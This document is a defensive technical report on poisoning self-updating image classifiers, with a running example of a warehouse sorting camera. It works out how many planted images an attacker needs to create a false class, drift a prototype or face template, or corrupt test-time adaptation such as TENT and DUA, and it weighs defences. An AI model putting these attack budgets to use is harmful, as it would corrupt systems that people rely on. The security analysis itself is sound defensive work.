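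The third method, *MINAS*, starts from labelled data for several known classes and can add several new ones as it finds groups of unexplained inputs. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) explains that methods of this family cluster the contents of their short-term memory when it is full, then validate the resulting clusters. Two later versions also check whether a cluster is a new class or an existing one whose members have changed. This check matters for the sorting camera because cartons that suddenly arrive lying flat are still cartons. But a label-free system has to judge this from distances between features, which may be large if the encoder was not trained on cartons viewed from above.

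Researchers still use MINAS as a comparison, usually under easier conditions than the camera's. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) runs it with a window of 1,000 inputs, the same size as the camera's batch. The paper treats streams in which a novel class makes up only 5% of inputs as extreme cases, while the camera's unseen class makes up 0.1%.

### A class from a single image

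*TALON*, the system of Wu and colleagues, doesn't wait for a group at all. It scales every feature vector $z$ and every prototype $\mu_c$ to length one and computes the cosine similarity between them, $s_c=z^\top\mu_c$. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold $\tau$, the image joins that class. If not, the image becomes the prototype of a new class:

$$\max_c\, z^\top\mu_c<\tau\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu_{\text{new}}=z$$

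Wu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.7 for one encoder and 0.75 for another, which correspond to angles of about 46 and 41 degrees. The method works only if images lie within that angle of their class's prototype. On a collection of pet photographs, the average angle was 65 degrees after ordinary training, so the model would have assigned a typical image to a new class. They therefore changed the training to pull each class together and push different classes apart. The average angle between an image and its prototype fell to 36 degrees, and the average angle between prototypes rose from 28 to 74. The average image now falls within the threshold, but by only five to ten degrees.

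A prototype made from one image is a poor summary of a class, so *TALON* moves it as more images arrive. If a batch adds $n$ images with average features $\bar z$, the update is

$$\mu\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\mu+\alpha\bar z,\qquad \alpha=\eta\cdot\text{conf}\cdot\frac{n}{n+\kappa}$$

and the result goes back to length one. Here conf is the average similarity of the new images to the old prototype. For known classes $\eta$ is 0.06 and $\kappa$ is 32, and for discovered classes they are 0.3 and 8. With an average similarity of 0.8, one new image moves a discovered prototype 2.7% of the way towards itself. Twenty images in one batch move it 17% of the way, but would move a known class's prototype only 1.8%. When Wu and colleagues added these updates to their improved training, accuracy on a collection of 196 car models rose from 49.0% to 52.7%, and on birds from 45.7% to 46.7%.

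Wu and colleagues rely on these small steps to keep stray classes harmless, but a stray prototype can do damage without moving. Their rule, as they give it, never deletes a prototype, and each new image is matched against stray prototypes in the same way as all the others. An attacker who planted a single image just outside a known class could capture later images from that class straight away. This is an inference, because Wu and colleagues did not test planted images.

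The main evidence in *TALON* concerns category explosion, the splitting of one class into many. SMILE and PHE are prone to this because they assign each image a binary code, and each distinct code can become a class. A code of $L$ bits allows $2^L$ classes, and a small difference between two photographs of the same car can flip a bit. On the car collection, SMILE made 4,788 classes with 64-bit codes and 896 with 16-bit codes, PHE made between 709 and 917, and *TALON* made 299.

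That is a large improvement, but still about 50% more classes than there should be. With the same threshold, *TALON* made too few classes on the birds. An operator without labels would have no direct way to tell whether the model was making too many classes or too few. Accuracy also improved on the cars. When both methods used the same encoder, *TALON* classified 53.5% of the car images correctly, compared with 36.2% for PHE.

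The standard accuracy measure keeps only as many of the largest clusters as there are real classes and counts everything else as an error. A planted class with a handful of images would therefore change the score by only a tiny fraction of a point, however much trouble it caused in use.

Letting a single image start a class would be reckless on the sorting camera. The detector flags 5,065 images a day, and each one that didn't resemble an existing class would start a new one. An attacker would need one or two submissions instead of 29. Wu and colleagues themselves recommend monitoring and human oversight for any real deployment.

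### What a minimum size costs

Twenty planted images are 0.02% of the camera's daily stream but 2% of a 1,000-image buffer. The second figure is the relevant one for clustering, because the detector has already removed most of the ordinary images from the buffer. A builder who reads that an attack needs some percentage of the data should check whether that means the stream or the buffer.

If the minimum is set as a share of the buffer, a rare class may never qualify. On this camera, the unseen class makes up only 1.4% of flagged images, so a 2% minimum would normally never admit it. A fixed number would at least let it qualify eventually.

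How long that takes depends on how many images are lost in detection and clustering. The detector flags 70% of novel images. Suppose clustering then puts half of the flagged images into the right group and scatters the rest. A class the camera sees 100 times a day yields 35 usable images a day, and a class it sees once a day yields 0.35. The attacker loses fewer images if the planted ones are almost identical, because clustering should keep nearly all of them together, leaving only the detector's losses. The table assumes the buffer keeps leftover images between rounds.

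| Minimum size | Images an attacker submits | Class seen 100 times a day | Class seen 10 times a day | Class seen once a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 | 14 hours | 6 days | 57 days |
| 50 | 72 | 1.4 days | 14 days | 143 days |
| 200 | 286 | 6 days | 57 days | 571 days |

If the minimum is raised from 20 to 200, the attacker needs 257 more photographs, which is perhaps a few days' work at a busy site. The class that appears once a day takes more than 500 extra days to reach the minimum. A large minimum therefore keeps out an attacker only by delaying rare classes far longer, though it may be worth having for other reasons, since Jafarzadeh and colleagues expect larger clusters to give better-defined classes.

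The 57-day estimate is also optimistic. By then the camera would have flagged almost 290,000 images, and if none were deleted, the 20 usable ones would be about 0.007% of the buffer. Few builders would store that many images, and clustering would probably have trouble finding such a small group. If the camera deleted images after 30 days, the class that appears once a day would have about ten usable images at any time and would almost never reach 20.

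The retraining threshold interacts with the minimum size. With a threshold of 250 images instead of 1,000, the camera would cluster about every 70 minutes. If it keeps leftover images after each round, the threshold mostly affects how soon it detects a class. If it empties the buffer, the threshold determines which classes can form, because a batch of 250 would hold about three images of the unseen class and a batch of 10,000 about 140. The batch of 10,000 would also give an attacker two days to assemble a cluster, instead of the five hours a batch of 1,000 allows. But a bigger batch helps rare classes much more than it helps an attacker, who can submit 29 images in an afternoon anyway.

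### Counting sources and days

Counting images favours anyone who can produce them easily, so a builder can instead count things that are harder to produce. The conditions below are supported by reasoning from the camera example, not by experiments.

If no more than five images from one supplier count towards the 20 needed for a class, the images must come from at least four suppliers. An attacker must then control four supplier accounts or slip objects into other suppliers' deliveries. How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to get an account. A supplier with a contract and an address is hard to fake, but on a website with free registration, an attacker can set up four accounts in minutes. Attackers can also get round the limit by using compromised accounts, like those in the Twitter attacks.

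The builder also has to choose what counts as a source. If the builder counts only suppliers, a failing lamp can still create a class, because it gives every supplier's goods at that site the same odd colour. Counting cameras would prevent this but would not stop an attacker whose objects pass several cameras, so the rule needs both counts. Even then, a software update that changed the colours on every camera at once would satisfy any such rule by accident.

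Source limits affect local classes the most. If only one supplier ships a particular container, that container never qualifies as a class, however many arrive. A reasonable exception is to let the class form but apply it only to that supplier's goods. If a supplier plants a class, this restriction also confines it to that supplier's own goods.

The builder might require a minimum time span, such as images from at least seven different days. The rule should count the days on which images arrived, because a rule that measured only the gap between the first and last image would let an attacker submit one, wait a week and then submit the rest. A patient attacker can still meet this condition, and the slow attacker described earlier, who submits five images a day, would need only one more day to do so.

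Unlike a large minimum size, a minimum time span mainly delays common classes. The class seen 100 times a day could have qualified in 14 hours but now waits a week, while the once-a-day class needs 57 days anyway and is not delayed further. For most classes a week's delay is harmless, but it defeats the purpose if the system exists to catch sudden changes, such as a new hazardous item on the line. A time span keeps out clusters caused by brief accidents, such as a stuck bottle or a lamp that someone replaces the next morning. A cluster caused by a scratched lens that nobody notices for a month would still get through, unless a source limit caught it.

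### Caps and trial periods

A cap on new classes limits the damage from a faulty rule. If the camera may add at most two classes a week, the number of classes can't grow out of control, and an operator who reviews the log has two entries to read instead of hundreds. But the cap doesn't stop an attacker from planting a single bad class. An attacker could also use up the whole allowance with two junk clusters a week, at 29 submissions each, and keep every real class waiting.

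The order in which the system fills its allowance matters too. Most of the buffer is false alarms, so if the system took the largest clusters first, a large group of blurred bottles would come before a small group of something new. Genuine classes also arrive in bursts, and if a supplier introduces ten products at once, the last would wait five weeks. Reaching the cap is probably most useful as an alarm, since a system that normally adds one class a month and suddenly has five to add has either encountered something important or gone wrong.

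During a trial period, the system matches new images to a discovered class and records the results, but doesn't let the class affect its decisions. The class is activated later if it keeps matching new images. DenStream, a method for clustering data streams, has a similar mechanism. According to *DenDrift* (2021), it gives each small cluster a weight that falls over time if the cluster doesn't change. It checks the weights periodically, treats low-weight clusters as outliers and leaves them out of the final result. DenStream is designed to keep up with changing data and doesn't itself delay activation, but its fading weights would remove a cluster created by a one-off accident without anyone having to find it.

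Fading is harsh on rare classes, though. If each image's weight halves every $h$ days and a class supplies $r$ usable images a day, its total weight levels off at

$$\frac{r\,h}{\ln 2}\approx 1.44\,r\,h$$

With a half-life of ten days, the count for the class seen 100 times a day levels off at about 505, but the count for the once-a-day class levels off at about 5. To reach 20, the once-a-day class would need a half-life of about 40 days. The fading rate therefore limits how rare a class the system can learn.

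A trial can also show how a new class affects its neighbours, which no rule can check beforehand. If the original classifier confidently labels a quarter of the new class's images as bottles, the new class is probably a second bottle class. An attacker can pass a trial by continuing to submit images of the planted object and keeping it distinct from known classes. Among genuine classes, seasonal ones are the most likely to fail a trial. Christmas packaging might form a cluster in December, attract no new images by mid-January and disappear before activation.

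The next table adds these conditions one at a time. The trial lasts at least 14 days and requires 20 more flagged images, all of which are assumed to match the new prototype.

| Conditions | Attacker | Class seen 100 times a day | Class seen once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 images | 29 images in a few hours | 14 hours | 57 days |
| Also seven different days | 29 images over 7 days | 7 days | 57 days |
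| Also a trial period | 58 images over 21 days | 21 days | 86 days |

Together, the time span and the trial lengthen the attack from an afternoon to three weeks and add about a month to the wait for the rarest class. That is a much better trade-off than raising the minimum to 200. One determined person with enough objects for 58 photographs could still carry out the attack, and the source limit helps only where identities are hard to obtain. A builder can also match the conditions to what a class is allowed to do. If a new class only adds an entry to a report, 20 images may be enough. If it diverts goods or stops the line, it should meet every condition and wait for a person's approval.

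## Limiting how far repeated updates can move a class

A class can change after it passes the class-creation rule, because many systems keep adjusting its prototype as new images match it. The adjustments let a class follow genuine changes, such as a carton's new label. They also let an attacker shift a class until it covers something else, by repeatedly submitting images at its edge that the system accepts and learns from. The studies below cover only this update step. They tested face recognition systems and an anomaly detector with one centre, so applying their results to discovered classes is an inference.

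### One planted image at a time

Suppose a class has four images whose average feature value is 0, and the system accepts anything within 10 of the average. An attacker wants it to accept an object at 16. The attacker first submits an image at 10, which the system accepts and learns from, moving the average to 2. The system now accepts anything up to 12, so the attacker places the next image there, and the average moves to about 3.7. After two more images, each placed at the new limit, the average is about 6.3, and the system accepts the object at 16.

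Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast an attacker can move a detector's centre towards a target. The detector accepts an input if it lies within a fixed radius of the centre, which is the average of earlier inputs. The attacker knows the detector and its data but can only add new points. Kloft and Laskov measure progress as the displacement $D_i$, the distance in radii that the centre has moved towards the target after $i$ planted points. The attacker's best choice is always a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target.

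If the detector starts with $n$ genuine points and remembers everything, the $k$-th planted point is one of $n+k$ and moves the centre by $1/(n+k)$ of a radius. Adding up these moves gives

$$D_i=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k}\ \le\ \int_n^{n+i}\frac{dx}{x}=\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n+k-1$ and $n+k$. The attacker therefore needs at least $n(e^D-1)$ points to achieve a displacement of $D$.

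A detector with a fixed window of $n$ points drops something whenever it adds a point. Every planted point then has the same weight, $1/n$, however many came before it, so

$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}$$

This formula is exact if the detector removes a copy of its current average, and holds on average if it removes a random point. Kloft and Laskov consider it no safer to remove the oldest point. Removing the point nearest to the new one keeps the stored data varied, but in their simulations displacement still grew in proportion to the number of planted points, and it grew faster when the data had more features.

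The table gives the minimum number of planted points for $n=1{,}000$ when no genuine points arrive in the meantime.

| Displacement | Unlimited memory | Window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Unlimited memory greatly increases the number of points an attacker needs to move a class a long way, but it hardly changes the number needed for a short move. An attacker whose object lies just outside a class therefore needs almost as few points as with limited memory.

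Of the systems described earlier, the running average used by Kaymak and colleagues has unlimited memory, while *TALON* behaves more like a fixed window, because the weight of a new image doesn't fall as the class grows.

### When genuine inputs pull the centre back

In practice genuine inputs keep arriving too. Suppose each new input is planted with probability $v$ and genuine otherwise, and let $i$ now count all inputs. A planted input pushes the centre $1/n$ of a radius towards the target. A genuine one pulls it back by $D_i/n$ on average, because genuine inputs still centre on the original position. With a fixed window, the expected displacement changes as follows:

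$$\mathbb{E}[D_{i+1}]=\mathbb{E}[D_i]+\frac{1}{n}\Big(v-(1-v)\,\mathbb{E}[D_i]\Big)$$

The push and the pull balance when the expected displacement reaches

$$\frac{v}{1-v}$$

This limit is about 0.05 radii if the attacker controls 5% of the inputs, 0.25 radii at 20% and one radius at 50%. An attacker who needs to move the centre farther than this can expect to fail, however long the attack lasts. A larger window slows the centre's movement but doesn't change the limit. With a window of 1,000 and an attacker who controls 20% of the inputs, the centre gets halfway to the limit after about 870 inputs, about 170 of them planted by the attacker.

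The result assumes that genuine inputs are independent of each other, keep the same distribution, average at the original centre and lie within one radius of it. It also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all of them, even after the centre has moved away. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial, because a real detector would start rejecting some genuine inputs. Those inputs would no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted inputs would rise.

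The limit also applies only to the average displacement. With $v$ at 20%, their variance formula caps the long-run standard deviation at about 0.03 radii for a window of 1,000 and about 0.2 radii for a window of 20, which is nearly as large as that average.

Kloft and Laskov then drop the artificial assumption and add an alarm. If the detector rejects more than a share $\alpha$ of genuine inputs, it returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. Provided that genuine inputs are spread symmetrically around the centre, the expected displacement is at most

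$$\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

For an attacker who controls 5% of the inputs and an alarm set at 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, barely more than the 0.053 given by the simpler formula. The sorting camera's detector rejects 5% of known images on an ordinary day, so its alarm has to be set higher, perhaps at 7%, which raises the figure to about 0.13 radii. This is a rough estimate, because the theorem assumes that the detector accepts every genuine input at the start.

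Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 69 attacks on web servers, in 20 groups. The attacks were close to normal traffic, 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. With a window of 250 and no genuine traffic arriving, an attacker had to replace at most 35% of the stored points. With genuine traffic arriving, the theory predicted that the attacker would need to send 5.5% to 15.2% of all requests, depending on the group. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted share of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

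The agreement is close, although Kloft and Laskov ran this check on only one attack. Controlling 15% of the requests to a busy website would be expensive, but they still don't consider a limit on the attacker's share sufficient protection by itself.

### Why a new class is easier to move

The limit $v/(1-v)$ is the number of planted inputs for each genuine one. For a prototype, only images that match its class count towards this ratio, because no others move it. The next table applies the formula to an attacker who submits five images a day to the sorting camera, assuming that planted and genuine images are equally likely to match the class.

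| Genuine images of the class per day | Planted share of the class | Expected limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.0005 radii |
| 100 | 4.8% | 0.05 radii |
| 10 | 33% | 0.5 radii |
| 1 | 83% | 5 radii |

In every row the attacker supplies 0.005% of the camera's daily images. A builder who calculated $v$ from the whole stream would conclude that the attack was harmless, which is true for a busy known class but badly wrong for a rare discovered one. Even the last row understates the danger, because once the prototype has moved far enough, genuine images stop matching it, $v$ becomes 1 and there is no limit on how far the prototype can move. If the attacker planted the class, $v$ may be 1 from the start.

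A new class is also easier to move because it contains few images. If it starts with 20, an attacker needs about 35 planted images to move it by one radius when the system has unlimited memory, or 20 when the system uses a window of 20 images. For a class that starts with 1,000 images, the attacker would need at least 1,718 with unlimited memory, or 1,000 with a window of 1,000. All of this is an inference, since Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that began with plenty of genuine data and never created a class.

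The alarm for rejected inputs is hard to use here too. To measure how often a class rejects its own members, the builder needs images known to belong to it, but no person has confirmed any of the images in a discovered class. If the builder holds back 20 images from the original cluster to test with, each rejection adds 5 percentage points to the measured rate.

Moving one class's prototype can also cause errors in other classes. In a system that matches images to the nearest prototype, the boundary between two classes lies halfway between their prototypes. If an attacker moves a discovered class's prototype one radius towards the bottle prototype, the boundary moves half a radius in the same direction, and the system mislabels some bottles.

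### Face templates that update themselves

Face unlocking is a more realistic test, because some systems learn from each face they accept. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues showed that a sequence of fake faces could gradually corrupt a simple face verification system. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* extended the attack to systems that store several templates per user. A template is the stored feature data that represents a person, so it serves the same purpose as a prototype.

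Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, made the attacker's task harder. Their attacker has only one photograph of the owner, can't see the stored template, and must stand in front of the sensor rather than feed it digital data. The attacker wears glasses with a printed pattern that shifts the system's reading of their face partway towards the owner's. The system accepts this face and adds it to the template, so later glasses can disguise the attacker less. The attack succeeds when the system accepts at least half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses.

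The researchers simulated the glasses on photographs of 400 people, combined into 1,000 attacker-victim pairs. Each template started with ten images. The system never discarded an image and used the same threshold for unlocking and learning. In the white-box tests, where the attacker also knew the recognition network, the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases within ten attempts. The table shows how the attack's speed depended on the way one network, FaceNet, compared a new face with the stored ones.

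| Comparison with stored images | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all images | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Average with more weight on recent images | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Nearest single image | 40% | 93% | 95% |

These differences fit the theory. Giving recent images extra weight works like a shorter memory and speeds up the attack. Comparing a new image with the nearest stored one involves no averaging, so each planted image can extend the accepted region by up to a full radius, however many genuine images the template holds. A system that stores examples of a discovered class instead of an average is likely to have the same weakness.

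Even the plain average failed quickly because it started from only ten images. Under the logarithmic bound, ten planted images can move it by at most 0.69 radii. That was evidently enough for the attack to succeed in most cases, so the attackers' faces can't have been far outside the threshold.

The owners would have noticed very little, since the system rejected them hardly more often than before. An alarm for rejected genuine inputs, as in Kloft and Laskov's defence, would have had little to detect for the same reason. Lovisotto and colleagues contrast this attack with an earlier one on a system that started with five images and discarded old ones. After five planted images, that system rejected its owner more than 40% of the time. Discarding old data therefore makes an attack both faster and easier to notice.

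In the black-box tests, where the attacker had to prepare the glasses on a different network, success fell to around 15%. Most failures happened because the system never accepted the disguised face. Keeping the encoder private therefore makes the attack harder. The figures come from simulated glasses, and real ones would have to work under changing light and at different angles.

### Checking the direction of updates

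Lovisotto and colleagues propose a defence based on the fact that the attacker always has to push the template the same way. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the template's centre and the $i$-th new image. The system computes the cosine of the angle between consecutive differences:

$$\cos\theta_{i+1}=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_{i+1}\|}$$

Genuine images should vary in different directions, so a value close to 1 is suspicious. If two consecutive images are too similar in direction, the system removes both from the template.

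However, some genuine changes also have a consistent direction. For example, images of someone with a new beard cluster in one part of feature space. To measure how often this causes false alarms, the researchers tested more than 1.1 million genuine updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair or glasses. The equal error rate is the error rate when the share of attacks the system misses equals the share of genuine updates it wrongly flags. For all groups combined, it was 7.7% for FaceNet, 7.9% for a second network and 5.4% for a third. For glasses alone, it ranged from 11.3% to 14.6%, probably because the networks had seen few people in sunglasses during training.

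With the threshold set at the equal error rate, the check caught over 99% of attacks at the second planted image, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photographs. That detection rate is higher than an error rate of 7.7% would suggest, presumably because the first planted images of an attack resemble each other more than later ones do.

The attacker in this test did not try to avoid the check. An attacker who waited for genuine updates between planted images would rarely produce two suspicious images in a row. If planted images make up 5% of a class and arrive at random, both images in a consecutive pair are planted only 0.25% of the time. The check is therefore weakest where there is plenty of genuine data, but there the genuine data already limit how far planted images can move the class. The check could be more useful for a rare class, which has few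 genuine images to hide planted ones among.

To check whether the prototype keeps moving in one direction over a longer period, a builder could also divide its net movement by the total length of its steps. The ratio is about 0.1 for a hundred equal steps in random directions and 1 for a hundred steps in the same direction. None of these studies tested this measure, and a slowly yellowing lamp would also produce a high ratio.

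### What phone makers document

According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID updates its stored data in two ways. After a successful match, it may keep the new data for a finite number of further matches before discarding them. If it narrowly fails to recognise a face and the user immediately enters the passcode, it takes another capture and adds that to its stored data. It discards the added data after a finite number of matches or when the user stops matching them. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* explains that a larger change in appearance, such as shaving off a full beard, requires the passcode before the update, and that the phone asks for the passcode after five failed attempts.

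Like a human label, the passcode confirms an uncertain image with evidence that doesn't come from the image. Expiry also helps, because an attacker has to keep renewing whatever they add. But Apple doesn't explain whether one temporary addition can help the next one qualify. If it can, an attacker could still move the class in small steps, but the class can't move far if every addition has to resemble the original enrolment.

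Other products handle updates differently. Apple's *Biometric security* states that Optic ID, the iris recognition in its headset, updates the enrolled template after each successful authentication. Google's *Unlock your Pixel device with your face* states that images taken during face unlocking update the face model over time, and mentions no limit or expiry. Users can also start some updates themselves. Samsung's *Use Facial recognition security on a Galaxy phone or tablet* describes an option to add an alternative appearance, which requires the user's security credentials. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* describes an "Improve Recognition" option that adds another face template.

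None of this documentation shows whether the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues would work on a current phone. They tested research networks on ordinary photographs. Face ID also measures depth, which a pattern printed on glasses doesn't change, and has a separate network to detect spoofing. The documents are more useful for showing how widely products differ in what they learn without the user's confirmation.

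### Comparing the defences

Every limit on updates also makes a class slower to follow genuine changes. The table compares several settings for a discovered class with 20 images. The middle column gives the effort an attacker needs to move the prototype by one radius when no genuine images arrive. The last column shows when the prototype has completed 90% of the shift if the genuine class moves by half a radius, perhaps after a redesign.

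| Setting | Attacker moves it one radius | It follows a genuine shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window of 20 | 20 images | 45 images |
| Unlimited memory | About 35 images | 180 images |
| Unlimited memory, first 20 images weighted like 1,000 | At least 1,718 images | 9,000 images |
| At most 0.01 radii of movement per day | 100 days | 45 days |
| At most 0.25 radii from the original position | Impossible | Never; it stops halfway |

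Unlimited memory on its own does little for such a small class. Giving the first images more weight makes an attack much harder, but if 70 genuine images a day reach the class, the prototype takes more than four months to follow the redesign. The extra weight also preserves errors in the original estimate. If images of a class typically lie a distance $s$ from its true centre, the average of 20 representative images typically misses that centre by about $s/\sqrt{20}$, or 22% of $s$. Many classes could tolerate that error, but the first 20 images may not be representative, because on the camera they may all come from one site in one afternoon.

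Capping the effect of each image only changes how many images an attack needs. *TALON*, for example, updates its classes in small steps, and its similarity threshold of 0.7 gives each class a radius of about 46 degrees. An image at the edge of a discovered class moves the prototype by about one degree if it arrives alone in a batch, so moving the prototype by a full radius takes about 47 images. Moving a known class that far would take about 875. In batches of 20, the discovered class would take about 140 images, because *TALON* gives each image less weight in a larger batch. These numbers are calculated from *TALON*'s update formula, not measured in tests, and assume that no genuine images arrive.

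A cap on how far a class can move per day is stronger, because extra images don't help the attacker. It slows the attacker but doesn't limit the total movement, so it is useful only if someone checks the classes that keep moving in the same direction. Source limits like those in the class-creation rule can also apply to updates, to reduce the attacker's share.

The builder could instead update the prototype only with images well inside the class, while still using the full radius to assign labels. If the inner radius is half the outer one, each planted image can move the prototype only half as far. But with hundreds of features, most genuine images may lie far from the prototype, at similar distances. An inner radius that small could then exclude nearly all of them, leaving too few to update the prototype.

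A fixed anchor is the only one of these defences that sets a firm limit whatever the attacker's share. The system stores the original prototype $\mu_0$ and refuses any update that would break the condition

$$\|\mu-\mu_0\|\le\rho\,r$$

where $\rho$ is the largest displacement allowed, in radii. For known classes the anchor comes from human-labelled data, and a builder can set $\rho$ to zero so that the prototype never moves, as Kaymak and colleagues do. For a discovered class, the anchor protects only what the system found at the start, so an anchored false class remains a false class.

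Lovisotto and colleagues object to a related defence, which restores the earlier template if several updates in a row move it outside a sphere around its old position. They point out that growing a beard can legitimately cause the same movement. Similarly, a redesigned carton may need a new anchor in the camera's model, which the builder should allow only after someone has looked at recent images of the class. A direction check can be used to choose which classes to look at first. Anchors also require a fixed encoder, because updating the encoder changes the features of every image and leaves the stored $\mu_0$ out of date.

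## Updating network weights from unlabelled inputs

Besides moving prototypes, some systems train the encoder or the classifier on unlabelled inputs. This helps them adapt to new conditions, but one bad update can affect every class. Most of the evidence comes from studies of test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself on the inputs it is classifying. The models in these studies had a fixed list of classes and no buffer, so applying the results to systems that add their own classes is an inference.

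### Why an error spreads

Moving a prototype affects its own class and the boundaries with its neighbours. Changing a weight in the network can affect any image. Suppose one layer turns its inputs $x$ into features $z=Wx$, and the system trains on a planted image whose layer inputs are $x_p$. If $g$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to that image's features, and $\eta$ is the step size, the update is

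$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,g\,x_p^\top$$

and the features of any other image change by

$$\Delta z=-\eta\,g\,(x_p^\top x)$$

In this formula, how far the other image's features move depends on how much its layer inputs overlap with those of the planted image, not on its class. If the planted image has layer inputs (3, 1, 0) and a carton has (0, 2, 3), their overlap is 2, while the planted image's overlap with itself is 10. The carton's features therefore move a fifth as far as the planted image's, in the same direction, although the two images have little in common. When engineers train on labelled data, labelled cartons pull these features back, but an update from unlabelled images has no such correction.

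Cong, He and colleagues (2023) plotted the features of 1,000 test images while feeding poisoned images to a network that adapts at test time (*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*). The more poisoned images they fed in, the more the features of different classes overlapped.

### Three kinds of update

Engineers take this risk because a frozen network can fail badly in new conditions. One network trained by Cong and colleagues classified 93.0% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 19.2% after a severe change in contrast. When it adapted to 40 batches of such images, its accuracy rose to 84.3%.

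The simplest methods adapt only the network's batch statistics. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each feature on a standard scale:

$$\text{output}=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Normally the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the training data and stay fixed. An adapting network can instead compute them from each incoming batch, so that a change affecting every image, such as dimmer light, largely cancels out. The result for one image then depends on the others in its batch. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across 19 ordinary images, and an attacker adds an image with a value of 20. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. An ordinary image with a value of 2 is now normalized to 0.22 instead of 2, so it no longer stands out. Later batches are unaffected unless the system keeps a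 running average.

Entropy minimisation also changes weights. TENT, the best-known example in these studies, trains the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ in each normalisation layer. It classifies a batch, measures how uncertain the model is about each image, and changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ so that the average uncertainty falls. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H$, with the same formula as for mixed labels in a cluster but applied to the model's class probabilities. With two classes, if $p$ is the probability of the first and $d$ is its lead over the second in logits, then

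$$\frac{dH}{dd}=-d\,p\,(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore always makes the model more confident in whichever class it already rates most likely. If the model gives an image a 60% chance of being a bottle and a 40% chance of being a can, the update raises the probability of "bottle", whether or not that is right. The model then uses the new scale and shift for every later image.

Training on pseudo-labels has a similar effect. The model takes its most likely class $\hat y$ as the label and trains to reduce $-\log p_{\hat y}$, as if a person had supplied that label. Some systems take the labels from a teacher, a second copy of the model whose weights $\theta_T$ slowly follow those of the copy in training, $\theta_S$:

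$$\theta_T\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_T+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_S$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.999, one update contributes 0.1% of the teacher's weights, and a hundred consecutive updates contribute about 10%. The averaging therefore limits the effect of a short burst of bad inputs, but not of a steady supply.

In the loop, pseudo-labels come from clusters. The way a system mixes its training data can make an attacker's share of that data much larger than their share of the incoming images. Suppose the sorting camera has ten known classes and one discovered class made from 20 planted images, which were 0.02% of a day's intake. If the system trains on equal numbers of images from each class, a common way to handle rare classes, the planted images make up 9% of the training data.

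Nicholas Carlini described an early attack on training of this kind in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021). Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. By adding images equal to 0.1% of the unlabelled set, Carlini could make the trained model misclassify a chosen image as a chosen class. The added images formed a chain from a correctly labelled image to the target, and training passed the first image's label along the chain to the target. More accurate training methods were also more vulnerable. Carlini poisoned a stored dataset before training, whereas later researchers attacked models already in use.

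### Attacks on adapting models

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on six adaptation methods. The attacker planted images in batches of 200, knew the model's current weights, and could see but not alter the other images in the batch. On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial damage such as blur and snow, ten planted images made the model give a chosen, unaltered image a chosen wrong label in at least 92.8% of trials. Five planted images succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials, depending on the method. CIFAR-10-C, the damaged version of CIFAR-10, was harder to attack, and a success rate of at least 82.9% required 40 planted images.

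An attacker could also make predictions worse across the whole batch. When the attacker planted 10% of the ImageNet-C images, TENT's error on the others rose from 45.5% to 75.0%. Most of these attacks targeted only the batch statistics. They worked best against the method that adapted only those statistics, but the weight updates in the other five methods gave little protection.

The camera takes about three minutes to collect 200 images. Ten planted images would be 5% of that batch but 0.01% of the day's images, so a builder who monitored daily totals would probably miss them.

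The attacker in Cong and colleagues' study had less access and couldn't see the target model's weights or other users' images. The attacker knew which adaptation method the target used, and prepared the planted images on a separate network trained on similar data. The attacker's only aim was to lower the target's overall accuracy.

DUA keeps running averages of the batch statistics and changes under 1% of the network's parameters. Ten planted images cut its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.2% to 41.8%. The first image gets a weight of about 10% in the running averages, and the weight of later ones falls gradually towards 0.5%. The first ten images therefore make up about 55% of the averages, which helps explain why so few were enough. The attacker didn't need a copy of the model, because the planted images were ordinary ones with random noise added. Random inputs had no effect on clustering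 in the studies described earlier, but a camera with a noisy sensor might damage a model that uses DUA by accident.

When 20% of the images were planted, TENT's accuracy fell by between 2.9 and 11.6 percentage points, depending on the test images. TTT, which trains the encoder to recognise how far an image has been rotated, was the easiest to attack. A frozen copy of one network classified 61.9% of blurred images correctly, but the adapting version's accuracy fell to 30.9% after 50 planted images and 27.0% after 100. Cong and colleagues attribute this to TTT updating the whole encoder, while the other methods change only the normalisation layers. But TTT also learns from a different task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating more weights.

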